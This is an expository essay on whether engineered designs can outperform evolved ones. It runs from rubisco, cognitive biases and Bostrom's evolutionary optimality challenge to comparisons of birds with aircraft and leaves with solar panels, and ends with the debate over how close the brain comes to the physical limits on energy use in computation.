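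Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews offered a chemical explanation in 2006. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are both small molecules with few features an enzyme can bind. Rubisco can distinguish them only late in the reaction, once the captured carbon dioxide has begun to resemble the product. Tighter binding at this stage reduces errors but slows the next step. Rubisco in each species might therefore be close to the best possible compromise for that species' surroundings.

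The data behind this view came from about 20 species. When Avi Flamholz and colleagues assembled data from about 300 in 2019, the trade-off between speed and accuracy appeared much weaker. The enzymes still varied remarkably little, with more than 95% of them fixing between 1 and 10 molecules of carbon dioxide a second. Flamholz and colleagues therefore kept the view that chemistry tightly constrains rubisco.

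Others doubt that the limits lie mainly in the chemistry. Hanson (2016), in *Breaking the rules of Rubisco catalysis*, wrote that measurements on diatoms, a group of algae, showed that biologists' thinking was more constrained than the enzyme. Cummins, Kannappan and Gready (2018), in *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation*, also challenged the chemical explanation. In a commentary on that paper, Tcherkez, Bathellier and colleagues (2018) wrote that the chemical mechanism was still only partly understood.

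Recent results support parts of both views. Bouvier and colleagues found that selection has continuously pushed plant rubisco towards greater speed and accuracy, so past versions, at least, were not the best available. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the enzyme's whole natural range, concentrating on the groups with above-average speeds, and found none that exceeded about 30 reactions a second at 30°C. A chemical limit would explain that result, but so would the descent of every natural rubisco from one ancestor. Telling these explanations apart probably requires an artificial enzyme that outperforms the natural ones under the same conditions. Engineered bypasses in plants reduce the waste but don't answer the question, because they change the chemistry around rubisco and not the enzyme itself.

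### Marcus's case against the mind

The psychologist Gary Marcus applied the idea of a kludge to thinking in his book *Kluge* (2008; the word has two spellings). His main example is human memory. A computer stores each item at a numbered address and can go straight to it, which Marcus calls postal-code memory. People find memories through cues instead, so the smell of floor polish may bring back a school corridor, while a neighbour's name won't come to mind. His evolutionary explanation, according to a review in Inlander, is that an ancestor who saw claws and heard a growl had to run at once. Publishers Weekly's review mentions mistaken eyewitness testimony in court as one modern consequence.

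Marcus traces other faults to the same source. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to notice and remember evidence that fits what one already believes. A memory that works by matching cues will do this almost automatically, because a belief is a cue that calls up similar cases. Limits on *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, show up in language. "The key the neighbour the landlord evicted borrowed opened the shed" is grammatical, but most readers lose track of who did what. A computer program could keep track by storing each phrase at an address.

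*Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, a 2026 review, objects that Marcus is too quick to infer a kludge from an error, which could also be an adaptation, a trade-off or a mismatch with modern life. Suppose that failing to jump away from a snake is 99 times as harmful as jumping away from a stick. Jumping is then the better choice whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%, so a well-designed animal will nearly always jump away from sticks. The review adds that several of the book's experiments have since failed to replicate, including the famous one in which words about old age made people walk more slowly.

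The reviewer's main complaint is about the rival design. Marcus wrote that "Having postal-code memory would have been terrifically useful for us", but he did not say how much storage it would need or how long a search would take. An address also helps only someone who already knows it. A person who hears a growl needs whatever is relevant to growls but doesn't know where it is stored. Marcus partly answered this by pointing to search engines, which use reliable addresses underneath and retrieve by cues on top. That hybrid meets the same needs, but nobody has shown that nerve tissue could run it within the brain's space and energy, so human memory may still be a constrained optimum. Premise 2, however, requires only that the hybrid exist in some material, and it already exists in computers.

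The reviewer also suggests that a limited memory might help learning. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network on sentences and found that it failed to learn the grammar with its full memory, but succeeded when he began with a very short memory and gradually lengthened it. This is weak evidence that limited memory helps people learn, because Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found that similar networks did no better when starting with a short memory, and today's language models learn grammar while taking in thousands of words at a time.

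Confirmation bias is harder to judge because the answer depends on what reasoning evolved to do. If it evolved to find the truth, a mind that weighed evidence for and against its beliefs equally would seem better. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly for winning arguments and judging other people's, in which case a habit of collecting points for one's own side is useful. They may be right, but an engineer who wants a machine to find the truth still has no reason to copy the habit.

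*A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* supplies some of the history that the reviewer found missing from Marcus. It proposes that the basic properties of nervous tissue first served perception and movement, and that using the same tissue for abstract problems makes departures from logic almost inevitable. This would make biases a product of tinkering, although a reused part can still be the best one available.

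### Forgetting and haste as economies

The most detailed reply to Marcus began with John Anderson's *rational analysis*, which asks what problem the mind is solving and what the best solution would look like. In 1991, Anderson and Lael Schooler asked how quickly a memory ought to fade. They examined words in *New York Times* headlines, words that parents spoke to young children, and the senders of Anderson's e-mail. In each case, the longer an item had been absent, the less likely it was to turn up on a given day. The chance fell roughly as a power of the time *t* since its last appearance:

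$$P \propto t^{-b}$$

If *b* were 0.5, for example, a word last seen four days ago would be half as likely to appear today as one last seen yesterday, and a word last seen sixteen days ago a quarter as likely. Human forgetting follows a similar curve, fast at first and then slow. Items that had appeared often were also more likely to recur, just as people remember often-repeated items better.

Anderson's explanation is that retrieval has a cost. The best policy is to look through memories in order of *p*, the chance that each is the one needed, and to stop when

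$$pG < C$$

where *G* is the benefit of finding the right memory and *C* is the cost of examining one more. Forgetting someone's old telephone number is then part of finding the current one quickly.

The match between the curves is good evidence that memory is tuned to its surroundings, but it does not rule out another memory that could do better with the same tissue.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths generalised this approach in 2020 under the name *resource-rational analysis*. They ask which mental strategy *h* is best among the set *H<sub>B</sub>* that a brain *B* can carry out, once the cost of thinking counts against the result:

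$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \big(\mathbb{E}[\text{benefit of } h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of } h]\big)$$

Resource-rational analysis offers an explanation of *anchoring*, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's original experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. On this account, people start at the anchor, adjust in steps, and stop when another step would not be worth the effort.

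An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a bias. Suppose a first guess is 40 points off, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the effort of a step is as bad as 2 points of error. Another step is worthwhile only while the error is above 10, because a fifth of 10 is 2. The best strategy stops after seven steps, with an error of 8.4 points that is always in the direction of the anchor.

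This account better explains why people stop adjusting their estimates early than why they start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Defenders answer that people were already thinking about that number because the experimenter had first asked whether the true figure was higher or lower. But a mind that started from its own sensible guess would need little more effort and would often end up closer to the true figure. If any part of anchoring is a kludge, it is probably the use of an irrelevant number as the starting point.

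Limited storage produces biases too. Naked Capitalism's *misremembering might actually be a sign your memory is working optimally* (2021) presents a resource-rational account of memory as a communication channel, in which storing something is like sending a message. Information theory shows what a small channel does to the message. If a quantity follows a bell curve and the channel carries *R* bits per item, the reconstruction with the smallest average squared error preserves, on average, only a share

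$$1 - 2^{-2R}$$

of the item's difference from the mean. Say that bookcases average 180 cm and somebody sees one of 220 cm. With one bit, the best memory system will recall it as 210 cm on average. The distortion is part of the best solution, because with so little information it pays to lean towards what is typical.

### Where the claim of optimality runs out

Resource-rational analysis leaves open where good strategies came from. Finding the best shortcut can be as hard as solving the original problem. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that the approach shifts this search to evolution. Kaznatcheev's proofs suggest that evolution may not be able to complete it, at least on hard fitness landscapes, where a population may not reach even a local peak in any realistic time.

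Gould and Lewontin's warning also applies here. A theorist who can choose the penalties and the available strategies after seeing the behaviour can make many errors look optimal. The accounts of anchoring and forgetting are more persuasive when they predict something new, such as that people will adjust further when mistakes are penalised more heavily, or when researchers measure the environment separately, as Anderson and Schooler did.

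Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception, but Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed the experiments and found that people still fall short of the best possible performance in many ways. People give the wrong weights to different senses when combining them, trade speed against accuracy badly, and misjudge how confident they should be. They also adjust too little to how common things are. A baggage inspector who learns that knives are very rare should demand clearer evidence before stopping a bag, but people in comparable laboratory tasks usually change their standard by less than they should.

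These results count against any broad claim that human judgements are optimal. They are weaker evidence of kludges, because the standard is often an ideal observer whose calculations take no time or effort, and because selection never favoured skill at sorting faint patches on a screen. Rahnev and Denison advise researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models that explain it across many tasks.

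To show that the human mind is a kludge, critics must show that a better design would fit in the same head. They have found many errors in human thinking but have rarely shown this. Marcus's opponents have shown that some biases are close to the best policy for a brain with limited time, energy and storage, which does not mean that nothing could think better.

*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* proposes measuring human ability on a more demanding scale, from zero to what is physically possible. On this scale, a successful defence of a bias also shows how to reduce it. In the anchoring example, a mind that needed a tenth of the resources for each step of thought would take seventeen steps instead of seven, and the error would fall from 8.4 points to 0.9. A memory with three bits per item instead of one would recall the bookcase as about 219 cm instead of 210. Both improvements require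 resources that the brain lacks, but neither requires a cleverer strategy or depends on natural selection having gone wrong.

More resources would not remove every bias. A doctor who has seen three patients with a new disease should rely on what she knows about similar diseases, and so should a machine with the same three cases and unlimited time to think.

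## When engineers can improve on an evolved design

If a proposed change to human memory or judgement would be an improvement, why has evolution not already made it? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, called this the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. They were thinking of drugs and genetic changes for healthy people, and they took the question seriously because medicine often fails even at the easier task of repairing a body that has broken down.

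Their method was to imagine evolution as a superb engineer and then look for places where the comparison fails, because people might do better there. They found three such places, which *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) later renamed and illustrated more fully.

### Three answers to the challenge

*Altered trade-offs* arise when the body evolved for conditions that no longer hold. Fitting a car with tyres for icy roads is far easier than designing the car. Human bodies evolved for hunting and gathering. People now have different resources and face different demands, so a change that would have harmed a hunter-gatherer may help an office worker.

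*Evolutionary incapacity* covers traits that would have helped our ancestors but that evolution could not produce, or has not produced yet. For example, no organism can make titanium bones. The appendix may be an example of a local optimum. Before surgery and antibiotics, people would probably have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix gets infected more often, so selection cannot remove it gradually. Other useful traits are still spreading because selection is slow. The ability to digest milk sugar well in adulthood began to spread within the last 10,000 years, and only about 35% of the world's adults have it, though the others can take a pill that helps them digest it.

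An engineer who expects to improve on a design because evolution was incapable of the improvement has to check that evolution could not have reached the same result some other way. For example, evolution's inability to make titanium bones does not explain why human bones break, because thicker bones would also break less often.

*Value discordance* means that people want something other than to have as many descendants as possible. Contraceptives are the clearest example. Natural selection would not have favored an ability to turn off fertility at will, so our lack of one is no evidence that contraceptives are dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues make the same argument about a drug that would make people lastingly happier, since discontent may have kept our ancestors striving.

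None of the three answers requires engineers to be better designers than evolution. Someone who changes a car's tyres only needs to know that the road is icy. A surgeon can remove a whole appendix in one operation, which selection cannot do. A mediocre mechanic who wants to collect rainwater could turn a BMW into a crude rain collector, even though he could never design the car.

If nobody can find an answer, Bostrom and colleagues advise looking for a hidden drawback. They mention the "Doogie" mice, which geneticists engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

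Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge assumes evolution's designs are optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution would only make people too cautious. But the challenge can also make people too confident. They can easily invent a story about why our ancestors lacked a trait, a habit Gould and Lewontin criticized, and a false story can lead them to dismiss the warning just as a true one can. Even a good answer to the challenge removes only one reason for pessimism. The proposed change can still fail for ordinary reasons, so Bostrom and colleagues recommend using the challenge to supplement clinical trials.

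### Food, birth and mathematics

Several of their examples concern thinking. The brain uses about a fifth of an adult's energy and about 60% of a newborn's. A brain that needed more energy could have been fatal to people who often went hungry, but many people today could eat more. The birth canal limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have relaxed that limit. Babies could instead have been born with small heads and matured for longer afterwards, but a long childhood used to be far more dangerous than it is now. These past limits are a good explanation for why evolution did not already increase brain growth slightly before birth or prolong it in infancy, and why a treatment that did so could be beneficial now.

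It is less certain that a larger brain would make anyone much cleverer. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4. The 2008 version gave 0.33, and a large 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so brain size accounts for between 6% and 16% of the differences in cognitive ability between people, and not all of that is necessarily cause and effect.

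Formal mathematics is a better example. Selection favoured a general ability to learn, which people now apply to algebra and reading, but it had little time or reason to favour those skills themselves. Bostrom and colleagues would not be surprised if fairly small changes to the brain greatly improved both, perhaps while weakening smell or the ability to find one's way by landmarks. They make a similar point about attention. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated on one thing for hours might have missed a predator, while an accountant has to concentrate on a spreadsheet.

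These examples support premise 2 for the abilities that matter most to science and engineering. They give less support to premise 4, because nobody has yet identified the small changes that would make people good at mathematics.

### The record of stimulant drugs

Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about caffeine and modafinil, a drug for people who cannot stay awake. Well-fed people could sleep less with little harm if sleep only saved energy, but it has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so nobody knows what people lose by sleeping less. The challenge is easier to answer for methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine, because they help people focus but make them notice less of their surroundings, a tradeoff that suits modern work.

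In practice, the gains from cognitive-enhancing drugs are small. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in which healthy adults took a single dose of a drug and then did cognitive tests. Methylphenidate improved scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 3 points on an IQ scale. Modafinil improved them by about 0.1 standard deviations, and amphetamine had no reliable effect.

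In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine on a task closer to real work. They asked 40 people to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer on the problems and made more moves than on a placebo, but the moves were worse and the results no better. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

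This is roughly what we would expect from the challenge. The drugs mostly strengthen chemical signals that the brain already makes, and evolution could have strengthened them too. We therefore can't answer that evolution was unable to make the change, and can only hope that modern needs differ enough from ancient ones.

### Birds and aircraft

A drug has to work within a living body, whereas an engineer who starts from scratch can leave most of the body out. Flight, Moravec's comparison, is the obvious place to see how much that helps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, collected figures on two animals and nine machines in AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). Some of them are:

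| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| *Gossamer Albatross*, a pedal-powered aircraft | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |

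The butterfly's huge lead in the last column is mostly due to its weight of about half a gram. The differences are much smaller after adjusting for weight, with the albatross two to eight times as efficient as the 747.

Even the albatross's lead comes partly from the wind. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided the bird's average speed over the ground, 12 metres a second, by the power its body uses in flight, about 50 watts, which leaves out the energy it takes from the wind. The 747 burns fuel for every kilometre, flies about twenty times as fast and carries some 400 passengers. Neither was designed simply to move the most weight per joule, and AI Impacts treats the comparison as weak evidence.

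In 2022 AI Impacts added a solar-powered drone with a score of 111.7 kg·m/J, about fifty times the albatross's, and it now concludes from this that engineers beat evolution on this measure. The score is wrong. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 km by the energy in one battery charge, although the drone recharged from sunlight during the flight, which lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. At one full charge a day, the score drops to about 1.8, level with the albatross's, and counting the sunlight that drove the motors directly would lower it further. The original score is also implausible aerodynamically. An aircraft's ratio of lift to drag must be at least its score multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, which here is about 1,100, and the best gliders reach about 70.

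The drone does show an advantage in endurance. *Extreme endurance flights by landbirds crossing the Pacific Ocean* tracked bar-tailed godwits, wading birds that fly non-stop from Alaska towards New Zealand, for up to 11,680 km and 9.4 days. When Hedenström (2010), in *Extreme Endurance Migration*, discussed these flights, the record for an earlier Zephyr was only 82 hours. He models a bird that burns a fixed share *x* of its current weight each hour and sets off with *f* times its lean weight in fuel. It can fly for

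$$T = \frac{\ln(1+f)}{x}$$

hours. A godwit burns about 0.42% an hour and starts with 1.21 times its lean weight in fuel, which gives 189 hours, or about eight days. Because of the logarithm, extra fuel buys less and less time in the air. To stay up for 1,500 hours, a godwit would have to start with fuel weighing more than 500 times as much as the rest of its body. The drone avoids the problem by collecting energy as it flies, with solar cells made of gallium arsenide, which no animal could grow.

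Godwits can consume and regrow parts of their own bodies, which no aircraft can do. They shrink their digestive organs before migrating to save weight, and burn some of their flight muscle on the way.

### Leaves and solar panels

Engineers have a clear lead over evolution in converting sunlight into stored energy. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship et al., 2011) compares plants with solar panels that split water to make hydrogen fuel, because plants store energy and panels alone do not. Commercial panels at the time turned about 18% of sunlight into electricity. Allowing for the changing angle of the sun (× 0.95) and the losses in splitting water (× 0.8) left about 14%, and imperfect voltage matching reduced that to 10 or 11%. Crops stored at most about 1% over a year. They reached 3.5 to 4.3% during rapid growth,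 so much of the gap comes from the months when a field is bare or growing slowly.

The remaining gap fits all three answers to the challenge:

- Leaves in full sun waste up to 80% of the light they absorb. Absorbing too much may still pay a wild plant, because it shades its competitors, but a farmer gains nothing when his crops shade each other (value discordance).
- Photosynthesis uses two light-collecting systems in series, and both draw on the same part of the spectrum. This nearly halves the efficiency they could have if each used a different part. Some of the chemistry came from ancestors that did not photosynthesise at all (evolutionary incapacity).
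- Carbon dioxide has become more plentiful since the industrial revolution, and plants have not adjusted to make full use of it (altered trade-offs).

Making solar panels, however, requires mines, furnaces and factories. Blankenship and colleagues point out that panels can't copy themselves or match plants at turning carbon dioxide into complex compounds. An oak grows its own light-collecting leaves from air, water and soil, and replaces them every spring.

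### Engineering inside the cell

Proteins and crops allow a stricter test, because the engineer's version still has to work in a living cell or be made by one.

Natural enzymes leave room for improvement. In 2011, Arren Bar-Even and colleagues collected measurements on several thousand of them and found that a typical one performs about ten reactions a second. Its overall efficiency, which also counts how readily it binds the molecule it acts on, was about a thousandth of the limit set by how fast molecules drift together. Enzymes in the central pathways that every cell depends on were about 30 times as fast as those in more peripheral pathways. This suggests that selection stops improving an enzyme once more speed would add little to survival, though the researchers also found signs of chemical limits.

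Designers have only recently made enzymes as efficient as a typical natural one. In 2025, Dina Listov and colleagues used a computer to design an enzyme for the Kemp elimination, a test reaction for which no natural enzyme is known to have evolved. Their best version carried out 30 reactions a second and was about as efficient as an ordinary natural enzyme. This was a large advance on earlier computer designs, though they built it from fragments of natural proteins. Progress has been harder where evolution has already produced a good enzyme. Blankenship and colleagues reported that attempts to make rubisco more selective for carbon dioxide over oxygen had been difficult.

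Engineers have done better by leaving rubisco alone and giving plants a way to process the by-product of its reaction with oxygen that uses less energy. An earlier team had given a small weed, *Arabidopsis*, a shorter pathway from the bacterium *E. coli*. Paul South and colleagues tested several such shortcuts in tobacco, which is easy to modify, and reported the results in 2019. In the best version, they combined a gene from a green alga with one from a pumpkin and made the plant move less of the by-product out of the compartment where photosynthesis happens. In field trials, these plants produced over 40% more biomass than unmodified ones. Potatoes with the same shortcut later yielded about 30% more tubers by weight in a season with heatwaves.

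The modified tobacco still grows from seed and heals its own leaves, so engineers can improve on an evolved design without giving up those abilities. They made several changes at once, using genes that tobacco was very unlikely to acquire naturally. But they changed only a small part of a plant that had already evolved, grew it in a tended field, and judged it by biomass. Nobody has shown that it would outcompete ordinary tobacco in the wild.

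### How far the pattern carries over to minds

Engineers tend to beat evolved designs when they drop requirements such as self-assembly, self-repair and local materials. Solar panels and airliners owe much of their advantage to factories, rare materials and repair crews, although even with this help aircraft have not clearly beaten birds on energy per kilogram. Engineers can sometimes match or beat evolved designs while keeping these requirements, as with engineered tobacco and with designed enzymes, which are at least level with ordinary natural ones. But they have not built from scratch anything like a whole bird or plant that assembles and repairs itself from local materials. The sample is also small, and people tend not to build machines for jobs that animals already do better.

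A computer, like an aircraft, avoids much the same requirements that living things have to meet. A factory assembles it, the power grid supplies its energy and technicians replace its broken parts, while a brain has to grow from a single cell, run on food and maintain itself without ever shutting down completely. Machines should therefore be able to outperform brains wherever those requirements limit brains. The requirements also explain why evolution never made a silicon chip, which answers the evolutionary optimality challenge for machines.

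The analogy between aircraft and birds is weaker for general intelligence. Aircraft are better than birds at carrying passengers, but no aircraft can also catch fish, dodge a hawk and raise a chick. A critic can argue that a general mind is more like a whole bird than like a single ability such as speed, and that engineers have had little success in copying whole birds. The best reply is that birds are hard to copy mostly because they feed, heal and breed, and a mind in a data centre doesn't need to do any of these.

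An engineered mind still needs to learn and to cope with unfamiliar problems. An engineer cannot drop these requirements as aircraft designers could drop a bird's need to lay eggs, because general intelligence consists of these abilities.

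## The brain and the physical limits on energy, size and speed

The brain evolved under limits on power, size and materials. The more those limits restrict its abilities, the more engineers can gain by dropping them.

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. It has to pass through the birth canal partly grown, and then fit inside a skull. Computers have no comparable limits, and their parts are far faster:

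| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 watts | about 1,000 watts for a leading AI chip; 21 million for the Frontier supercomputer; hundreds of millions for the largest data centres |
| Switching parts | 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections | more than 100 billion transistors on a leading chip |
| Fastest switching | about 1,000 times a second | about a billion times a second |
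| Fastest signals | about 100 metres a second | about 150 million metres a second |

The speed figures come from Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a web essay that started much of the dispute described below. The figure for Frontier's power use comes from *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), which appeared when Frontier was the world's fastest supercomputer.

A neuron does much more than a transistor, so comparing the number of neurons in a brain with the number of transistors in a processor is of little use. Speed is easier to compare. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light. In that time, at most about 250 neurons can fire one after another in a chain, while a processor performs about 250 million steps. The brain makes up for this with billions of neurons working at once.

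### Thin axons and big brains

A neuron's signal is a pulse of voltage that travels along a fibre called an *axon*. With thinner axons, more neurons would fit into the same skull and sit closer together. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the journalist Douglas Fox explains what stands in the way. The pulse depends on *ion channels*, proteins in the axon's wall that open to let charged atoms through. They are so small that ordinary heat makes them flicker open and shut, so a neuron has to rely on the average of many. If each of *N* channels is open with probability *p*, the fraction open at any moment typically strays from *p* by

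$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

When *p* is 10%, the error is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 channels and 3 points for 100. A thin axon has room for few channels, and each one that opens also shifts the axon's voltage more than it would in a thick one.

Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where a single ion channel opening by accident can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain are already close to this width. They probably produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channel proteins would open by accident less often, but the neuron would need more energy to open them.

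Thicker axons carry pulses faster but use more energy and space. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises pulse speed by only about 40%, as expected if speed grows with the square root of width. To double the speed, an axon must be four times as wide, which quadruples its energy use and makes its volume sixteen times as large.

If a brain gets ten times as many neurons and each stays linked to the same share of the others, it needs a hundred times as many connections, and most of them must be longer. Large mammals' brains avoid this by grouping neurons into modules with few long-distance links between them. Even so, white matter, which consists mostly of axons, takes up a larger share of larger brains. *Beyond scaling* (2026) compares this growth in wiring to the growth in computation in today's language models, which compare every piece of text with every other, so that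 doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that brains probably give up some computing power to save space and energy.

In many mammals, neurons get larger as the brain grows. This is one reason why a cow, with a brain over 100 times the size of a mouse's, does not seem any cleverer. Primates do better because most of their neurons stay small. A rodent with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human has, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that our ancestors could get enough energy from food to support that many neurons only after they learned to cook.

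These limits leave some room for brains more powerful than the present human one. The Dutch neuroscientist Michel Hofman modelled the effects of wiring and signal delay and estimated that processing power would peak in a brain between two and three times the present size. Laughlin doubts there is a hard limit and told Scientific American that he expects diminishing returns.

Fox also suggests that life may already have arrived at the best plan for a brain, because the circuits for vision, smell and navigation in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals share a basic arrangement. This similarity is some evidence of a good design for neurons, but it is no evidence about other materials, because all these animals inherited neurons and ion channels from a common ancestor. The copper wires in a chip can be a tenth as wide as the thinnest workable axon and carry signals a million times faster.

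### The least energy that a bit can cost

Physics also sets a limit that applies to any material. To erase a bit is to reset it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the number of possible states of the whole world to shrink in this way, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory loses, in the form of heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the smallest possible amount:

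$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this gives

$$1.38\times10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 2.97\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

Neurons use far more energy per bit than the Landauer limit. Laughlin and colleagues exposed the eyes of blowflies to flickering light that carried a known amount of information, and estimated the energy their cells used. According to Collell and Fauquet (2015), in *Brain activity and cognition*, each bit took about 5 × 10^-14 joules, which is 17 million times the limit. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, puts the energy needed to send a bit across a *synapse*, the contact point between two neurons, at about 10^5 *kT*, and the energy needed to store one by changing a synapse at about 5 × 10^6 *kT*. These figures are roughly 100,000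 and 10 million times the limit.

It would be wrong to conclude that a better brain could do the same work on a millionth of the energy. The Landauer limit is the cost of erasing a bit infinitely slowly, and it includes nothing for sending the bit anywhere. It also makes no allowance for reliability. If an energy barrier of height *E* keeps a bit in place, heat knocks it into the wrong state with a probability of about

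$$p = e^{-E/kT}$$

An energy barrier of *kT* ln 2 gives an error rate of one half, which makes the bit useless. A barrier of one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or 54 times the Landauer limit) lowers the error rate to about 6 in 10^17. If the machine loses the barrier's energy each time it uses the bit, the need for reliability alone accounts for nearly two of the missing orders of magnitude.

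### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the physical limit. Cannell gave three arguments that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a computer of any size.

The first is about wires. Cannell treated a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, each of which has to receive the bit from the tile before it and pay the cost of a reliable bit, about one electronvolt. That comes to roughly 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). He allowed that low voltages and elaborate error correction might reduce this to 10. Real chips use between 10 and 100, which he saw as a striking confirmation. His figures for the brain imply about a billion metres of wiring that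 carries 10 bits a second, and the tile model then gives

$$10^{18}\ \text{nm} \times 10\ \text{bits/s} \times 10^{-19}\ \text{J} = 1\ \text{watt}$$

which is within a factor of ten of what the brain's wiring seems to use.

Cannell's second argument treats a synaptic event as a multiplication, accurate to about 8 bits in the more precise synapses. A synapse multiplies by adding up the charge of many separate ions. Random variation in their number blurs the result, so 8-bit accuracy takes about 100,000 ions. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, one multiplication uses 10,000 electronvolts, about half a million times the Landauer limit. Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky can arise from different assumptions about what the synapse does with this energy. The synapse looks very wasteful if it only handles one bit, but it is close to the best that Cannell thought possible if it has to multiply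 to 8-bit accuracy with noisy parts.

He also compared the brain with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. He estimated that a 2021 GPU did about as many operations a second as a brain but used 300 watts, compared with the brain's 10, and that the GPU was only one or two orders of magnitude from its limits.

### The 2023 prize contest

In 2023 a reader who had given a talk on Cannell's views organised a contest for the best technical arguments about them. The contest drew over 100 comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners, who received $150 each, partly funded by Cannell.

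One of them, the physicist Steven Byrnes, criticised the tile model. If someone raises the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire over a tenth of a nanosecond, the change travels at half the speed of light and crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Landauer's argument applies to copying because two neighbouring bits that could have been in any of four combinations (00, 01, 10 or 11) end up in one of two (00 or 11). The parts of Byrnes's wire never held different values, so there is nothing to erase between one nanometre and the next.

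Ege Erdil, another winner, had suggested looking for a real cable that broke Cannell's bound, though he doubted that one existed. A further comment found one, a rigid coaxial cable of a type sold for radio equipment. If one watt of signal at 5 gigahertz enters 100 metres of it, about nine-tenths turns into heat on the way. The capacity of the cable follows from Claude Shannon's formula

$$C = B\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

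where *B* is the bandwidth, *S* the power that arrives and *N* the power of the noise. With a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz and only thermal noise, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and the length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well over a hundred times less than the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as the floor.

Such a cable is about as thick as a thumb, far too thick to wire a chip or a brain. The comment attributed the higher figure for chips to "a wide range of engineering constraints", not to any theoretical minimum. That is enough to refute the tile model as a law of physics, but it leaves open how close a very thin wire could come to the cable's performance.

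The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil won for a long post on the time and energy needed to erase a bit, whose calculations and experiments impressed the jury. In an earlier post, DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's extra factor of about 50 for reliability, arguing that a machine needs a high energy barrier to hold a bit securely but does not have to lose that energy when it erases the bit. DaemonicSigil also argued there that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, and that multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, for a total of 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell's figure for a synapse is about 30,000 times higher.

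In reply to the earlier post, Cannell said that all conventional computers throw that energy away, as brains do, and that the figure of 0.32 electronvolts ignored the wiring inside a multiplier. He said he had only ever meant irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build. A *reversible* computer would avoid erasing bits and could in principle use less than the Landauer limit for each step, but few people work on them and nobody knows whether they will ever be practical. Critics pointed out that he had often written, without this qualification, that the brain was near the limits of computation, which is a much bolder claim. He accepted that he should have included it.

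The organiser, a self-described layman, finished much more sceptical than he started. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, but he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

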